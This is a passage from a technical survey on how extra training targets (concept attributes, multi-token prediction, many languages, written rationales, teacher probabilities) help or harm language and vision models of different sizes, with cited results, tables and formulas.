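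Koh and colleagues analyze a linear model of this situation. An input of $d$ numbers determines $k$ attributes, apart from noise with variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the attributes determine the target, apart from noise with variance $\sigma_Y^2$. With many training examples, the excess error of a bottleneck, divided by that of direct prediction, is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}$$

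For ten attributes and 100 inputs, the ratio is 0.18 if the attributes have a tenth of the target's noise variance, 0.55 if the variances are equal, and 0.92 if the attributes have ten times as much. A few clean attributes therefore help most. But these ratios come from a model in which the target depends on the input only through the attributes. This is plausible for the knees, because radiologists grade them by those same features.

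A bird species' typical values for the 112 attributes in CUB are enough to identify it, but a single photograph may not show the tail or the legs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier was only 37.5% accurate, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. A model that relies only on the attributes could do better than 37.5%, since one annotator labeled each photograph and made mistakes, and an image can show finer differences than yes/no answers record. Still, the gap suggests that bottleneck models get much of their accuracy from something other than the attributes.

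In the training data, all photographs of a species have the same attribute labels, which agree with the annotators' answers for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network can therefore predict the labels perfectly by recognizing the species and recalling its typical attributes. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on the answers for individual photographs instead, its species accuracy fell from 72.6% to 58.2%. The shared labels gave better accuracy, despite being less faithful to each photograph, because they contained more information about the species.

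Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the photograph each attribute prediction could use. A simple classifier given only the predicted attributes identified the right species 72% of the time when the network could use the whole bird. Its accuracy fell to 43% with patches of 33×33 pixels and to 16% with patches of 9×9. The smaller patches also made the attribute predictions worse, and the networks differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. Even the 33×33 network, when trained on the species-wide labels, located attributes of the body near the body only 18% of the time, often relying on the head instead. Training with labels for individual photographs raised the figure to 46%.

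Training the network with 33×33 patches on attributes and species together raised the species accuracy recoverable from the predicted attributes from 43% to 55%, but lowered the accuracy of the attributes from 90.4% to 70.6%. Some of the attribute outputs had come to encode the species instead of the attributes they were named for, which recovered some of the species accuracy lost because the set of attributes was incomplete.

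A bottleneck can still help when it blocks a misleading shortcut. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The direct network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

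When the set of attributes is incomplete, Koh and colleagues suggest also connecting the image directly to the prediction, so that the prediction doesn't depend on the attributes alone. Another way to avoid that dependence is to use the attributes only as an extra training target, which was their most accurate method on ordinary bird photographs. The network can then learn from the attributes and still use information in the image that they leave out.

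## Experiments with extra prediction targets at different model sizes

Training language models to predict several upcoming tokens, rather than just the next one, tends to make small models worse at writing code and large models better. Translation models show a similar pattern when they learn many languages at once. Size explains only part of this, because changes to the training method can reduce the harm without changing the model's size, and some tasks interfere with each other even in a very wide network.

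### Predicting four tokens instead of one

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models at six sizes with and without extra targets. Their network has a shared trunk $S$, which turns the text so far into features, and $n$ heads $F_1, \ldots, F_n$, each a single transformer layer. Head $i$ predicts the token $i$ places ahead, and one matrix $U$ converts the output of every head into scores for the vocabulary:

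$$P_i(\,\cdot \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U F_i(S(x_{\le t}))\big), \qquad L = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_i(x_{t+i} \mid x_{\le t})$$

With $n = 1$, this is ordinary next-token prediction. With $n = 4$, almost every token in the training text is a target four times, predicted from one, two, three and four places back. The dataset contains no more information, but the shared features have to support more predictions. At test time, developers can discard every head except the first, or use the others to draft tokens for the first head to check. Drafting speeds up generation, which is one reason developers use the method in production models.

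Gloeckle and colleagues think the extra targets help by emphasizing decisions that shape the text that follows. Suppose one token in a program is hard to predict but largely determines the next few. A head that predicts one of those later tokens from the text before the hard token has to predict the hard token implicitly as well. By their count, four-token prediction gives such a token a weight of ten in the loss, compared with four for an ordinary token.

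They trained every model on at least 91 billion tokens of code and tested it on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Parameters | MBPP, next token | MBPP, four tokens | Difference | HumanEval, next token | HumanEval, four tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3B | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
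| 0.6B | 4.7 | 3.0 | −1.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| 1.3B | 6.8 | 7.4 | +0.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| 3B | 11.1 | 12.7 | +1.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| 6.7B | 23.9 | 26.0 | +2.1 | 12.8 | 13.8 | +1.0 |
| 13B | 26.0 | 30.5 | +4.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 | +1.7 |

The smallest models solve so few problems that their losses look minor in these results. But with 100 attempts per problem, four-token prediction lowered the MBPP score by 9.8 points at 0.3B and 7.2 points at 0.6B, and raised it by 2.2 points at 13B. The size at which the method starts to help also depends on the measure. On HumanEval with 100 attempts, four-token prediction still lowered the 1.3B model's score by 1.8 points.

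The design may exaggerate the effect of size. To keep the total number of parameters equal, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one trunk layer for every head they added, so next-token prediction in a four-token model passes through three fewer layers. Those three layers are probably a larger share of a small network than of a large one. Two-token prediction removes only one layer, and its features have to support fewer predictions. It lowered the single-attempt MBPP score by 0.1 points at 0.3B and 0.6B, and raised it by 4.5 points at 13B, as much as four-token prediction did.

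Large models did not gain on every kind of task. On multiple-choice tests of language understanding, a 7B model trained to predict the next two tokens did as well as an ordinary next-token model, and one trained to predict four did slightly worse. On GSM8K, the two-token model was ahead after 200 billion tokens of training but behind after 500 billion. As with privileged information, the advantage disappeared when the learner had more data.

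Small models can also gain the most from an extra target when it helps them learn something they would otherwise miss. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters on children's stories, then tested them on stories whose characters had invented two-token names. Once a name has appeared, a model can complete later mentions by copying it. Models with 30 million parameters or fewer learned to copy much better with two-token prediction, but models with 100 million or more did not. When the training data included books, which make copying useful earlier, only the two smallest models still benefited. The extra target didn't help the larger models because they learned to copy with next-token prediction alone.

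### Room, optimization and conflict

Harm that fades as models grow could have several causes. The network may have too little room for features that serve all the targets, as in the linear theory of shared layers. It may have enough room but be hard to optimize, either because training fails to find those features or because the extra targets add noise that disturbs the main task. Or the tasks may conflict, so that learning one makes the shared features worse for another.

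These explanations predict different results. If the network lacks capacity, adding parameters should fix the problem. If optimization is hard, a new schedule or a cleaner gradient should fix it without any change in size. If tasks conflict, the problem should depend on which tasks the network learns together, and it may persist in a wide network. The causes can also combine, since a network needs more capacity to keep conflicting tasks separate.

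### Later tests on small models

*KORMo* (2025), a paper on an open Korean–English language model, compared next-token and multi-token prediction using a 1.33B model and 60 billion tokens of English text. Next-token prediction averaged 43.4% over nine benchmark scores and multi-token prediction 41.4%. With multi-token prediction, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 65.2% to 49.1%, while accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 23.0% to 27.6%. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so both of its scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the rise is weak evidence about what the model learned. The paper concludes that a model of this size lacks the capacity for the harder objective, but it tested only one size and suggests that 60 billion tokens may also have been too few.

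Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, found that increasing model size wasn't enough to make multi-token prediction work well on general text. At 7B parameters, models trained with it were less accurate than models trained with next-token prediction on seven of nine standard benchmarks. They argue that the exact identity of a distant token is too hard to predict. They instead trained models to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, which a model can do well without knowing each token's exact position.

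The 7B model trained with this easier target beat next-token prediction on seven of the nine benchmarks, and even a 340M model improved on several, including a rise from 74.9% to 79.8% on science questions. An extra target can therefore help a small model if the target is easy enough. The two kinds of extra target are harder to compare, because the multi-token models had three trunk layers removed to make room for their heads, while the ranking needed only one additional output matrix and left the trunk intact.

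Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, separated the effects of richer targets and richer inputs. They generated strings from a known grammar with three characters, so they could check whether a model's output was valid. A tokenizer that grouped characters in threes helped a model with 85 million parameters and harmed one with 2.4 million. This tokenizer changed both the inputs and the prediction targets, so they also tested each change alone. Using three-character blocks as inputs helped at every size, but predicting them helped larger models and harmed smaller ones, even though the models kept only the first predicted character when generating text.

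The harm to small models thus came from the prediction task. Huang and colleagues suggest that a finer-grained target helps large models, which tend to overfit, and hurts small ones, which already underfit. The result is consistent with small models lacking capacity, but optimization difficulties might also keep them from learning the finer target.

Predicting one extra token had almost no effect on a 1.3B language model that uses about 260 million parameters per token. Its average benchmark score went from 51.0% to 50.8% or 51.1%, depending on the version. Adding entries for two- and three-token sequences to the model's input vocabulary raised the score to 52.4% by itself and to 53.7% together with the extra target. The extra target became useful once the model had better inputs, although the computation per token barely changed. However, the new entries added about 13 billion parameters,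 so capacity in this case depends on where the parameters are as well as how many there are.

### Changing the training at a fixed size

If hard optimization causes the harm, adding the extra targets gradually might help small models. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, tested this at 1.3B and 3B parameters. Their forward schedule starts with next-token prediction and adds one more token at equal intervals. Their reverse schedule starts with all the targets and removes them one by one. The table shows the loss of models with up to four targets, in bits per byte of unseen text (lower is better). The figures for the two schedules are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

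| Training | 1.3B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Four tokens throughout | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Forward: one to four | about 1.15 | about 1.09 |
| Reverse: four to one | about 1.11 | about 1.06 |

Both schedules reduced the harm, but neither beat ordinary next-token prediction. The forward schedule recovered roughly a quarter of the lost performance and the reverse schedule about two thirds, so focusing on the tested task at the end of training mattered more than an easy start.

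By the end of training under the reverse schedule, the model no longer has to predict the extra targets. This frees capacity as well as removing noise, so the schedule's success doesn't show that optimization was the problem. The forward schedule is better evidence of an optimization problem because it ends with all four targets in a network of the same size. Its improvement must come from the course of training, though part of it may reflect less time spent on the extra targets.

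Byte-level models behaved differently. Four-byte prediction with the reverse schedule gave a loss of about 1.12 at 1.3B parameters, compared with 1.14 for next-byte prediction, and about 1.05 at 3B, compared with 1.07. A token in this dataset averages about 3.5 bytes, so predicting four bytes ahead covers little more text than predicting one token. This again suggests that small models can benefit from extra targets that are not too demanding. All of these models trained on the same text, which is only 1.7 billion tokens long, and the results could differ with more data.

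Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, gives the sharpest test of hard optimization, because it changes only the gradient. Take a head that predicts a token several places ahead, and let $p$ be its list of probabilities. Let $q$ be the probabilities that the model's next-token head gives for the same token later, when it has read everything before it. If $x$ is 1 for the token that actually appears and 0 for all others, the gradient on the head's features is

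$$U^\top(p - x) = \underbrace{U^\top(p - q)}_{\text{toward the later prediction}} + \underbrace{U^\top(q - x)}_{\text{residual}}$$

Suppose the early head gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and the next-token head later gives it 0.6. The early head's shortfall is 0.8. More context would have removed 0.4 of this, and the other 0.4 is a residual that the model could not predict even with that context. Much of the residual is chance, since a text can often continue in several ways. Teoh found that the residual made up about 80% of the gradient that the extra heads sent to the shared trunk, and that its signal-to-noise ratio was less than a quarter of the other part's.

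Teoh's "soft" version removes the residual from the gradient that reaches the heads and the trunk. Each head then learns to match the model's own later prediction, a form of self-distillation. Unlike Gloeckle and colleagues, Teoh added three heads without removing trunk layers, so a shallower trunk can't explain the results. The table gives perplexity (how uncertain the model is about the next token) on unseen text. The last column gives the share of the harm that the soft version removed.

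| Base model | Next token only | Standard multi-token | Soft multi-token | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167M | 15.23 | 15.98 | 15.95 | 4% |
| 332M | 13.07 | 13.60 | 13.55 | 10% |
| 689M | 11.44 | 11.83 | 11.72 | 28% |
| 1.2B | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 | 47% |

At 1.2B parameters, almost half of the harm to next-token prediction came from a part of the gradient that Teoh could remove without adding any parameters. At 167M, removing it made almost no difference. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the soft version's accuracy was lower than that of next-token prediction at the two smaller sizes, but higher by 0.2 points at 689M and 0.6 points at 1.2B.

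The soft version trains each extra head on the model's own predictions, which are worse in a small model. The smallest model may therefore have gained so little because the soft version replaced a noisy target with an inaccurate one, so the remaining harm isn't necessarily due to limited capacity. Teoh's results show that hard optimization causes much of the harm at 1.2B, but they don't establish the cause at 167M.

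### Many languages in one model

Multilingual translation provides a cleaner test of room, because researchers can vary the model, the amount of data and the languages separately. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained networks with 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters. For each language they compared the loss of a model that translates only that language with the loss of a multilingual model:

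$$\frac{L_{\text{one language}} - L_{\text{many languages}}}{L_{\text{one language}}}$$

When 15 million English–Spanish sentence pairs made up a fifth of the training data, training on the other languages severely harmed performance on Spanish in models with 11 and 44 million parameters. It did no harm at 176 million parameters and helped substantially at 704 million. With a quarter of the Spanish data and 32 times as much data in other languages, the largest model's loss on Spanish was more than 10% lower than if it had trained on Spanish alone.

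Two further results suggest that interference came from limited model capacity rather than conflict between languages. When Spanish had its full dataset, it made little difference whether it was paired with French or Chinese, although French is far more similar to Spanish. And a 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million Spanish examples showed almost the same pattern of harm and benefit as a 44-million-parameter model with 3.8 million. Both the model and the data were four times as large, so interference depended on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data.

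Training choices also contributed. Developers often oversample rare languages by using a temperature $T$, which makes the chance of sampling a language proportional to its share of the data raised to the power $1/T$. This dataset has about 332 times as many sentence pairs for Czech as for Gujarati, but at $T = 5$, a common setting, training uses Czech only about three times as often. Shaham and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 or 2 usually reduced the harm to common languages in the two larger models without hurting rare ones. They suspect that some earlier reports of severe interference resulted from a poor choice of temperature.

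Similarity between languages mattered more in a much larger study of models that predict text instead of translating it. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and scored how much each of 38 languages helps or harms each of the others in a 2B model. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals. A score of zero means that a model trained half on each of two languages needs exactly twice as many tokens as a single-language model to reach the same loss, so neither language helps the other. The mean score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't.

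At a fixed model size, the amount of interference depends on which languages the model learns together, as we would expect if the tasks conflict. But Longpre and colleagues also found that the penalty for adding languages fell as models grew, with the training data held at 25 billion tokens. Larger models seem better able to keep poorly matched languages separate.

*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) defines two conditions for a representation that serves every language equally well, and proves that the capacity needed to meet them grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would add as much to the requirement as going from 100 to 1,000. In the paper's experiments, quality still fell as languages were added, by an amount that depended on the data, the computing power and the evaluation method.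 The proof covers only how a model arranges its representations, and a model also has to store each language's words and grammar. Still, the result suggests that trained models use their capacity much less efficiently than they could.

### Instruction tuning

Two well-known Google experiments seem to conflict on whether small models can learn many tasks at once. Both fine-tuned language models on datasets rewritten as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced FLAN, which used about 60 datasets. Tuning improved the largest models' performance on types of task they had not trained on, but worsened it for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. A year later, Chung, Hou and colleagues reported in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language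 Models* that Flan-T5 outperformed the original T5 at every size from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

Flan-T5 was trained on more than 1,800 tasks, so if the number of tasks alone used up a small model's capacity, tuning should have harmed small Flan-T5 models more than small FLAN models. But Flan-T5's training data included prompts with worked examples and written reasoning, which FLAN's did not. Flan-T5 also started from T5, a family of models trained mainly to fill gaps in text. These models follow prompts poorly before tuning, so they have more to gain from it. With so many differences, the two results don't identify why the outcomes differed, but they do rule out a fixed size below which instruction tuning harms a model.

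*English is Not All You Need* (2026) later found that fine-tuning Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models on more languages generally improved accuracy or left it unchanged. The one clear exception was a 0.6B model learning to call software functions. Its accuracy rose until it had four or five languages, then fell slightly. The same model showed no such decline in mathematics, and the 1.7B and 8B models showed none on either task, so the limit depended on the task as well as the size of the model.

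### Interference that persists in wide networks

In *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*, Li, Ju and colleagues (2023) treated membership in each of the 100 largest YouTube communities as a separate yes/no prediction task. They trained a neural network on one target task together with one other task at a time. Some of these partner tasks improved accuracy on the target and others reduced it. Widening the network did not remove this negative transfer.

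They then chose a target and the partner that harmed it most, and widened the hidden layer in steps from 32 to 2,048 units. The partner reduced accuracy on the target at every width. In the linear theory, two tasks need only two shared features to stay independent, so 32 units should have been more than enough. A second, more powerful type of network gave the same result.

Li and colleagues attribute the harm to differences in how the communities connect. The network classifies a user partly from information about the people around them, and that information spreads along different paths in different communities. Partners that helped a target tended to have connection patterns more similar to the target's. This suggests that the tasks conflict, although the evidence on width comes from a single pair, which they chose because its interference was the strongest.

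Conflict between tasks is difficult to separate from hard optimization here. If even the narrowest network had room for both tasks, the harm must arise because training leads the tasks to share features anyway. To keep unsuitable tasks from sharing a network, Li and colleagues trained models on random groups of tasks, measured which tasks did well together, and gave each resulting cluster its own network. This improved accuracy over a single network for all tasks.

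## Experiments with written rationales at different model sizes

Small language models often lose accuracy when they learn to write a long rationale before every answer, but they usually gain accuracy when the rationale is an extra training target that they can skip at test time.

Suppose a question asks how many eggs remain after a cook takes 5 from three boxes of 12. The rationale is "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 5 = 31". Researchers use such rationales in three ways. They can put solved examples with rationales in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. They can train the model to write the rationale first and the answer second, so that the answer depends on the rationale it has just written. Or they can train it on two separate tasks, answering the question and writing the rationale, and later ask only for the answer.

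### Rationales in the prompt

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters, comparing prompts that contained eight worked examples with written rationales to prompts whose examples gave only the answers. Rationales raised scores only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical rationales and did worse than when they answered directly. On GSM8K, rationales more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, but on single-step problems they made little difference or reduced accuracy.

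Wei and colleagues used control prompts to test three explanations for the gains. If a model only needs more computation before it answers, writing a row of dots should help too. If it only needs the right equation, writing the equation alone should be enough. If a rationale mainly makes relevant knowledge easier to retrieve, it should help even when it comes after the answer. On GSM8K, scores with dots or with rationales after the answer were about the same as without rationales, and equations helped little, so the written steps themselves seem to matter. The dots test is the weakest of the three because the model wrote only as many dots as the equation had characters, which is usually much less text than a full rationale.

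Even a model with 137 billion parameters often failed because of a minor mistake, such as a calculation error or a missing step. Wei and colleagues read 50 rationales that led it to a wrong answer, and 46% of them were almost correct.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?*, placed explanations after the answers in the prompt, and again only the largest models gained. But large models did not always gain. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, tested the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. It scored 80.6% without explanations, 80.8% with explanations after the answers, and 73.7% when it wrote its reasoning before the answer.

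The threshold of 100 billion parameters applied to the models of 2022 but was not a general limit. With rationales in the prompt, PaLM solved about 57% of GSM8K using 540 billion parameters. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, later trained much smaller models on short rationales. One with 1.5 billion parameters solved 71.7% of GSM8K, and one with 3 billion solved 82.0%. The experiment shows that a small model can reach good answers by writing out its steps. It doesn't measure how much the rationales contributed, because it did not include a version trained without them and the models had already had far more training on mathematics than their predecessors.

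### The learnability gap

Which rationales a small model should learn from is a separate question. Li, Yue and colleagues trained each of ten students on the same problems with different rationales and compared its average scores $P$ on five mathematics benchmarks:

$$\Delta_{\text{long}} = P_{\text{long}} - P_{\text{short}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{large}} = P_{\text{large}} - P_{\text{small}}$$

The first difference is the student's performance with long rationales minus its performance with short ones, and the second is its performance with a large teacher's rationales minus its performance with a small teacher's. A negative difference means the student did better with the short rationales or the small teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues call this pattern in small students the *small model learnability gap*.

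Li, Yue and colleagues took their training problems from the 7,500 in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters wrote the long rationales, which include checks and changes of approach, and an ordinary model of the same size wrote the short ones. In the second comparison, the teachers had 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. They kept only problems both teachers had solved, so wrong answers in the training data cannot explain the differences.

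| Student | Long minus short rationales | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short rationales, and all five larger ones did better with long rationales. The evidence about teacher size is weaker. Two of the five benchmarks are so small that one problem changes the score by 2.5 or 3.3 points. Five problems on one of them account for 2.5 of the 3.5 points that the smallest Qwen model lost with the large teacher. The same student lost only 0.6 and 0.7 points with two other pairs of teachers. The evidence about rationale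 length is stronger because the difference also appears on the larger benchmarks. For example, the 1.5B model scored 10.7 points lower on MATH and 7.9 points lower on GSM8K after training on long rationales than after training on short ones.

Length itself caused some of the trouble. After training on long rationales, Qwen2.5-3B wrote an average of 3,385 tokens per response, compared with 576 after training on short ones. In one example, it repeated itself without stopping. Li, Yue and colleagues always had the model write its most probable next token, which makes such loops more likely, so sampling might have reduced the gap. They also found that the tokens whose ranking changed most in training were mostly stylistic words, such as "wait" and "But".

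The gap also depended on prior training, even among models of the same size. A 1.5B Qwen model specialized in mathematics lost much less from long rationales than the general 1.5B model, and it gained more from the large teacher. Base models generally had a larger gap than instruction-tuned versions of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small general models lack knowledge of the subject. The specialized and instruction-tuned models may also have had less to learn about the style of the teachers' rationales, having already seen many similar texts.

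Mixing long and short rationales helped small students. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9% with one part long rationales to four parts short ones, compared with 43.4% for short rationales alone and 40.3% for long ones alone. Mixing rationales from the large and small teachers in the same ratio gave 45.8%, about six points more than either teacher alone. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the one-to-four ratio was the best of several tested on the same five benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B is a cleaner test, because the ratios were compared only on the Qwen model. It scored 35.1% with the same mix of long and short rationales, compared with 33.1% for short ones alone and 32.5% for long ones alone.

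### Whether more data closes the gap

The learnability gap compares two kinds of training, so a negative value doesn't mean that training on long rationales made a student worse than it was before. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, compared models before and after such training. They trained nine instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 220,000 long rationales from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

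With 8,000 rationales, accuracy fell at every size. On three mathematics benchmarks, the 14B model dropped from 50% to 45%, and Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original 24%. Larger models needed fewer examples to recover. The 14B model was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 examples and reached 66% after 32,000, when Qwen2.5-1.5B had only just passed its original accuracy. The two weakest cases had still not recovered after 220,000 examples, with Gemma-3-1B at 15% and Qwen2.5-0.5B down from 14% to 11%.

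As the dataset grew, Luo and colleagues also raised the number of examples per update from 8 to 128, while keeping the learning rate the same. Every run therefore made between 3,000 and 4,000 updates, but each update on the smallest dataset averaged over only eight examples and was much noisier. The runs on 8,000 rationales also went through the data four times, compared with twice for the largest dataset. These settings may have caused some of the damage at 8,000 examples, although Luo and colleagues chose them after a preliminary search.

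Luo and colleagues' explanation is that a student picks up the style of long reasoning before the skill. After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen models paused to reconsider in about 75% of responses, up from below 5%. For the 1.5B and 3B models, those responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. To separate the effect of length from knowledge of mathematics, the researchers also tested the models on random arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations. After training on 8,000 rationales, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30%, while its responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens.

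Longer responses give a model more chances to make mistakes. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time and never catches an error completes eight steps correctly 85% of the time, but 40 steps only 45% of the time. At 99.8% per step, it completes 40 steps correctly 92% of the time, so a long rationale reduces a more reliable model's accuracy much less. A model that actually checks its work can do better than these figures. In the sample responses from the arithmetic test, the model trained on 8,000 examples restated equations and repeatedly wrote "wait" but still made similar mistakes, while a model trained on 64,000 verified its steps more effectively.

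Reinforcement learning widened the gap between models trained on a few long rationales and models trained on many. Luo and colleagues applied GRPO, with a reward for the right final answer, to Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Models first trained on 8,000 long rationales stayed below models trained on none, while those trained on 128,000 learned faster and finished well above both groups. This was true even of the 0.5B model, which started reinforcement learning below its original score and finished about 13% above the baseline in relative terms. This benefit would not have been visible in an evaluation done right after training on rationales.

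### Rationales as an extra target

In both experiments so far, the student had to write a rationale to reach its answer. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) removed that requirement in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. They used the 540-billion-parameter PaLM to write rationales for training questions, then trained much smaller T5 models on a weighted sum of two losses, one for the answer and one for the rationale. A short prefix before each question determined whether the student produced the answer or the rationale. At test time, they used only the answer prefix, so the student answered directly.

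Hsieh and colleagues compared this method with training the same student to write the same rationales before its answers. The table gives accuracy for a T5 model with 220 million parameters. In e-SNLI and ANLI, the model judges whether one text follows from another, and in SVAMP it solves arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
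| Rationale, then answer | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Rationale as a separate target | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

The last two rows have the same student size, pretraining and rationales. Writing the rationale first helped slightly on two tasks and hurt slightly on the other two, while making it a separate target helped on all four. Hsieh and colleagues also found gains for models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters. On e-SNLI, the smallest model did better with an eighth of the training data than it did with ordinary training on all of it.

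Li, Chen and colleagues used explanations from GPT-3 and found gains in even smaller models. The table compares training on answers alone with training on answers and explanations.

| Student | CommonsenseQA, answers only | With explanations | OpenBookQA, answers only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 48.3% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 51.7% |
| 220M | 63.1% | 64.5% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| 770M | 72.6% | 74.4% | 61.6% | 64.6% |
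| 3B | 81.8% | 82.5% | 76.6% | 78.6% |

The gains range from 0.7 to 3.0 points and show no clear trend with size. They may be somewhat inflated, because Li, Chen and colleagues chose the weight on the explanations from nine values, and for CommonsenseQA they chose it using the same questions they reported scores on. The two larger models also had only one run each. The gains still appeared at every size on both tasks, in contrast to the results for long rationales before the answer.

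The gains were larger with few training examples. On CommonsenseQA, explanations raised the 220M model's accuracy by 6.2 points with 100 examples, from 27.1% to 33.3%, but by only 1.5 points with the full dataset of 9,741. The best weight on the explanations was also higher when data were scarce. Privileged information also helped most when the student had few labels.

Using the rationale as an extra target is less demanding for the student because it never has to rely on the rationales it writes. Even if they are terrible, the student can still benefit if learning to write them improved its internal features. Similarly, attributes helped Koh and colleagues' bird classifier as a side task but hurt it as a bottleneck. Separate losses also let the developer choose how much weight to give the answer. When the rationale and answer form a single text, an answer of a few tokens may follow a rationale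 of hundreds, so most of the loss comes from the rationale.

The order of explanation and answer mattered little in this setting. For the second task, Li, Chen and colleagues tried explanations without the answer, after it and before it, and all three improved on training with answers alone.

The quality of the rationales mattered. Hsieh and colleagues repeated their experiment with rationales from a 20B-parameter model instead of a 540B one. The 220M student still beat ordinary training on all four tasks, but its gain on SVAMP fell from 2.9 points to 0.4. A small student can therefore benefit from a much stronger teacher when it doesn't have to reproduce the teacher's reasoning at test time. According to Li, Chen and colleagues, earlier researchers found no gain over ordinary training when they used two of the same multi-task methods with explanations written by crowd workers, which were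 sometimes inconsistent.

This approach is limited by how much computation a model can do before its first token. Most of these tasks are multiple-choice or classification problems, which a model can often answer in one step. A competition problem may need far more computation than a small model can do before it starts writing, in which case the model has to write the steps down. Parity is an extreme case, which Wies and colleagues showed a network can learn when it writes intermediate results.

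### When a better teacher produces a worse student

A teacher can give a student the probability of every possible next token instead of a written rationale. These probabilities also carry more information than the token that appears, but they raise a similar problem because the student may not be able to match them. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the *capacity gap*.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students trained only on the teachers' probabilities. Let $L_T$ be the teacher's loss on unseen text, and let $\tilde L_S$ be the loss that the student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. For a student with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the fitted law is

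$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}} \left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1} \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where the other letters are positive constants. The second term is the student's shortfall, the amount by which its loss exceeds the teacher's. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, and it grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, and the student gets worse once the second effect is larger.

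With the published constants, a student with 198 million parameters and 128 billion training tokens should reach these losses:

| Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 2.48 |
| 2.2 | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.47 | 2.47 |
| 1.9 | 0.58 | 2.48 |

Ordinary training would give the same student a loss of 2.48. Of the four teachers, the one with a loss of 2.2 helps the student most, while the weakest and the strongest don't improve on ordinary training. The law's predictions can be off by about 1%, or 0.025 here, which is almost as large as the whole dip in loss. However, Busbridge and colleagues also observed the U-shape in their experiments.

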